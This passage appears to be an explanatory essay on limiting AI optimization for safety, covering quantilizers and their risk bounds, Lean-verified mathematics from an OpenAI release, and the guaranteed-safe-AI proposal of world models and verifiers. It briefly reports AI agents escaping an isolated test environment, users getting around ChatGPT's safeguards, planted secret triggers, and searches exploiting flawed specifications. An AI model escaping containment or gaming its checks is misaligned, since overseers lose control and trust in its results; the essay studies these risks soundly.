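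A restriction may also cover less than it seems to. A program can limit the configuration bits, but the circuit's behaviour also depends on the chip. Thompson's robust circuits, for example, had a clock but reportedly still exploited glitches. AI developers face a similar gap between setting a rule and enforcing it, as when OpenAI's agents escaped from their isolated test environment.

### Searching less hard

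Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed keeping all of an optimizer's options available but not always choosing the one with the highest score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a program whose only task is to win money on the stock market. Its score does not count the harm of a market crash, so it has no incentive to avoid causing one. A maximizer always picks the highest-scoring option, which may score so well because it does harm that the score ignores.

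Taylor called her alternative a quantilizer. It needs a base distribution, which is a way of picking options at random that people already trust, such as taking the design of a randomly chosen engineer. The quantilizer then works in three steps:

1. Rank the options by their score.
2. Keep the best ones, which together make up a fraction q of the base distribution.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability.

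With q = 0.1, it picks at random from the best tenth of engineers' designs.

A short calculation limits the harm this can do. Let p(x) be the probability of option x in the base distribution, and c(x) its hidden cost, which is never negative. Discarding everything outside the best fraction q makes each remaining option 1/q times as likely as before, so

expected cost = (1/q) × Σ p(x) c(x), over the options kept

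≤ (1/q) × Σ p(x) c(x), over all options

= (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

The second line can't be smaller than the first, because it only adds terms that are zero or positive. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is or which options incur it.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the engineers' designs hides a dangerous dependence, such as one on temperature that makes a circuit fail on hot days. In the worst case, that dependence also gives the design the highest score. Out of 10,000 equally likely designs, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the 1,000 top-scoring ones, so it picks the dangerous one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. With q = 0.0001 it keeps only the dangerous one, and the bound on the probability of picking it rises to 1, which guarantees nothing.

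If the scores follow a normal distribution, the gain in performance is also easy to calculate:

| q | Average score, in standard deviations above the average design | Cap on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | None |

Each tenfold cut in q adds less to the score than the last but multiplies the cap by ten. Under these assumptions, mild selection therefore gives most of the benefit for little of the risk. But the cap applies to a single choice, so a company that used q = 0.1 for 1,000 separate products could expect up to one dangerous design among them.

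The bound depends on how rare dangerous designs are in the base distribution. By the 3/n rule for failure-free trials, showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 designs are dangerous would require testing about 30,000 without a failure, using tests that can reveal the danger. Unconstrained evolution has no base distribution with a known failure rate. It starts from random strings of configuration bits, and nobody knows how many of these produce circuits that depend on one chip or one temperature.

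A base distribution of engineers' designs is easier to trust, but it limits novelty. A quantilizer that uses it is less restrictive than a ban, because it can make a rare good design up to 1/q times as common. But it could never have returned the tone discriminator, because a design that no engineer would produce has a base probability of zero.

Some critics object that a system can come into conflict with people even if it pursues its goal only moderately. The bound partly addresses this objection, because if trusted people almost never choose plans that cause such a conflict, a quantilizer based on their choices will rarely choose such plans either. This reasoning fails if the base distribution consists of random plans, since their danger is unknown.

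It is also unclear how to build one. No program can score every possible option, and in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant called the training of a quantilizer an open problem. One approximation is to draw n options from the base distribution and take the best. An option can win only if it is among the n draws, so

probability of choosing x ≤ n × p(x)

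This is the same bound with n in place of 1/q. In the example, a firm that asks ten engineers for a design and builds the best one caps the risk at 1 in 1,000. An AI system that imitates engineers could supply designs more cheaply, but someone would first have to establish that its designs are no more often dangerous than theirs. Thompson's search ran roughly 250,000 tests. Even if these had been independent random draws, the bound would have allowed about 250,000 times the base risk. Evolution selects more strongly than independent draws do, because each generation builds on the last.

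### Machine-checked mathematics

A quantilizer limits the search because the score misses some dangers. If a check misses nothing that matters, the search needs no limit. Mathematics comes closest to having such a check, since a proof either follows from the axioms or doesn't.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased internal AI model. They form 372 families of related results and came out of an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. For many results, the company also supplied a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

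A Lean file contains a theorem in formal notation and a proof of it. For example, the theorem might be that the sum of two even numbers is even, meaning that if m = 2a and n = 2b for some whole numbers a and b, then m + n = 2c for some whole number c. The proof sets c = a + b, and a small program called the kernel confirms that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) follows from the rules of arithmetic. As with equivalence checking for circuits, the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how.

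Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%, or about 156 of the 372. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives about a third, perhaps because it counts the results differently. OpenAI acknowledged that the level of verification varied and that proofs without a formal check might contain errors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

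The warning proved correct within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues add that 14 more needed repairs, which they consider normal in research mathematics. Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend thought OpenAI should have started by announcing the manuscripts that had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

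Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worried about the majority that had no Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. These failures matter for judging the successes because a failed attempt can produce a wrong proof that looks right to an informal reviewer. If the model failed on 3,600 problems and 1% of those failures produced such a proof, the release would contain 36 wrong results, and posing more problems would add more. If Lean's kernel has no bugs, it would reject all of these proofs, however many attempts the model made.

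The kernel checks only the theorem in the file, which may not be the one mathematicians care about. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Mistakes are easy to make. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a paper can change meaning. A mistake can also make a theorem's assumptions contradictory, in which case the theorem is true whatever it concludes, just as any claim about "every even prime number greater than 2" is true because no such number exists. A search rewarded for satisfying the kernel could exploit such a mistake, much as Layzell's radios exploited a flawed formula.

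In September OpenAI published a paper giving a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result stands, but the paper that mathematicians study explains a proof that the computer did not check.

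Formal proofs can also take more work than ordinary ones. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, describes a problem whose 18-page solution could cite a deep earlier result. The Lean version had to derive that result from first principles because nobody had added it to Lean's standard library.

Formal proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce. Quanta Magazine reports that in September a swarm of Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in about 13 million lines of code, and that by 9 November the company could do it in 30 hours. Axiom Math, a start-up, formalized a classification of mathematical groups that fills tens of thousands of pages, and says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while doing so. The share of results without a formal proof may therefore shrink. People will still have to check that the formal statements match the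 intended ones, although a statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Mathematics has no unmodelled physics, because the axioms define the objects that a theorem is about. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending proofs to AI systems that act in the physical world. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
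- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The approach does not depend on how developers built the AI system or on anyone being able to explain it. The verifier can also check individual outputs instead of the whole system. For example, an engineer could let an AI system propose control programs for a drone and fly the drone only with programs for which the verifier finds a proof.

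Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't give enough confidence. Evaluators had examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Someone could also plant a secret trigger that testers could not practically find. They point to bridges as a model for progress. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging, but bridge engineers also use generous safety margins, which cover part of what their theory leaves out.

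The strength of a guarantee depends on the quality of the world model, which the paper ranks from level 0 to level 5. Level 1 is a black-box simulator learned from data. Level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 is a model formally proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

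A model can be sound without predicting everything exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that where prediction is too hard, as with human behaviour, the model should include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier should show that the system is safe for each of them. Digital logic similarly treats every voltage within a given range as the same bit, so designers don't need to predict the exact voltage.

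Like the theorem statements in Lean, the safety specification may not match what people intended, and this is harder to check. A mathematician can compare a formal statement with the published problem, but developers have no such original for "never gives harmful advice", because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it. Developers could instead forbid advice that the system believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to determine what it believes. According to the paper, clear, hand-written specifications are likely to work mainly in narrow settings, such as keeping a robot from colliding with things.

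The 2024 paper expressed the hope that machine learning would make formal proofs much easier to produce. The large formalizations of 2026 support that hope and help with the verifier, but they don't provide an accurate model of a hospital or a formal definition of harm.

### Where unmodelled physics enters a proof

An obvious criticism of guaranteed safe AI is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the system safe for n steps, then

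probability that the system stays safe ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a system takes one step per second and ε is one in a million. The guarantee is 92% for a day, 55% for a week and 7% for a month. A 99% guarantee for a year requires an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. By the 3/n rule, supporting that ε through observation alone would require about 300 years without a model error. With the proof, engineers have to test for rare errors in the model instead of rare failures of the system, which is just as hard.

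An optimizer can also increase ε. If it proposes plans until the verifier approves one, it tends to find plans that the model wrongly predicts are safe, just as a search for radio chips favours layouts whose performance the surrogate overestimates. An error rate measured in ordinary use would then understate the error rate among the plans the optimizer selects.

The paper also argues that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is plausible for long plans, but Thompson's search produced a circuit that worked well on its own chip without using any model of the circuit's internal timer. An AI system that learns by trial and error might also become effective through mechanisms that nobody has modelled. Even if a system contains an accurate world model, people may be unable to extract it in a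 form they can audit.

Another reply is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so experts can examine each one. This is an advantage, but an effect that nobody thought of will be missing from the model, leaving experts no written assumption to examine. The paper's definition requires the model to cover all future effects relevant to safety, and no proof inside the model can confirm that it does.

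Layzell's radios are an example. A circuit model of the evolvable motherboard might treat an open switch as a complete break and copper tracks only as connections between components. Engineers could use that model to construct a valid proof that no information reaches the board except through its input wires. The real board nevertheless picks up signals from nearby computers.

A more cautious model would let any piece of metal carry an arbitrary voltage from outside. The proof would then fail until the engineers put the board in a metal box and added the box's shielding to the model. Such a model can protect against signals that nobody has identified, such as those from a computer or a soldering iron, but only if someone first realises that a copper track can act as an aerial.

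Dalrymple and colleagues also consider deriving world models from fundamental physics, whose best theories they regard as completely accurate in some domains. They expect the computation to be immense. There is no sign that any of the evolved circuits depended on unknown laws, so better laws would not have been enough to model them. Engineers lacked facts about particular objects, such as the leakage in one part of one chip or the presence of PCs in the room. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this limit, noting that physics can't determine whether a molecule is poisonous without data about human cells.

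When engineers don't know a physical value exactly, they can assume a wide range for it, as digital designers do, or measure it on each chip. Assuming a wide range allows one proof to cover every chip, but it excludes designs that need an exact value. If the model allowed each stray capacitance to vary over a wide range, the verifier would probably reject the tone discriminator, even though the circuit worked. Measuring each chip could make such a circuit verifiable, but engineers would first have to discover what served as its timer, then repeat the proof for every copy.
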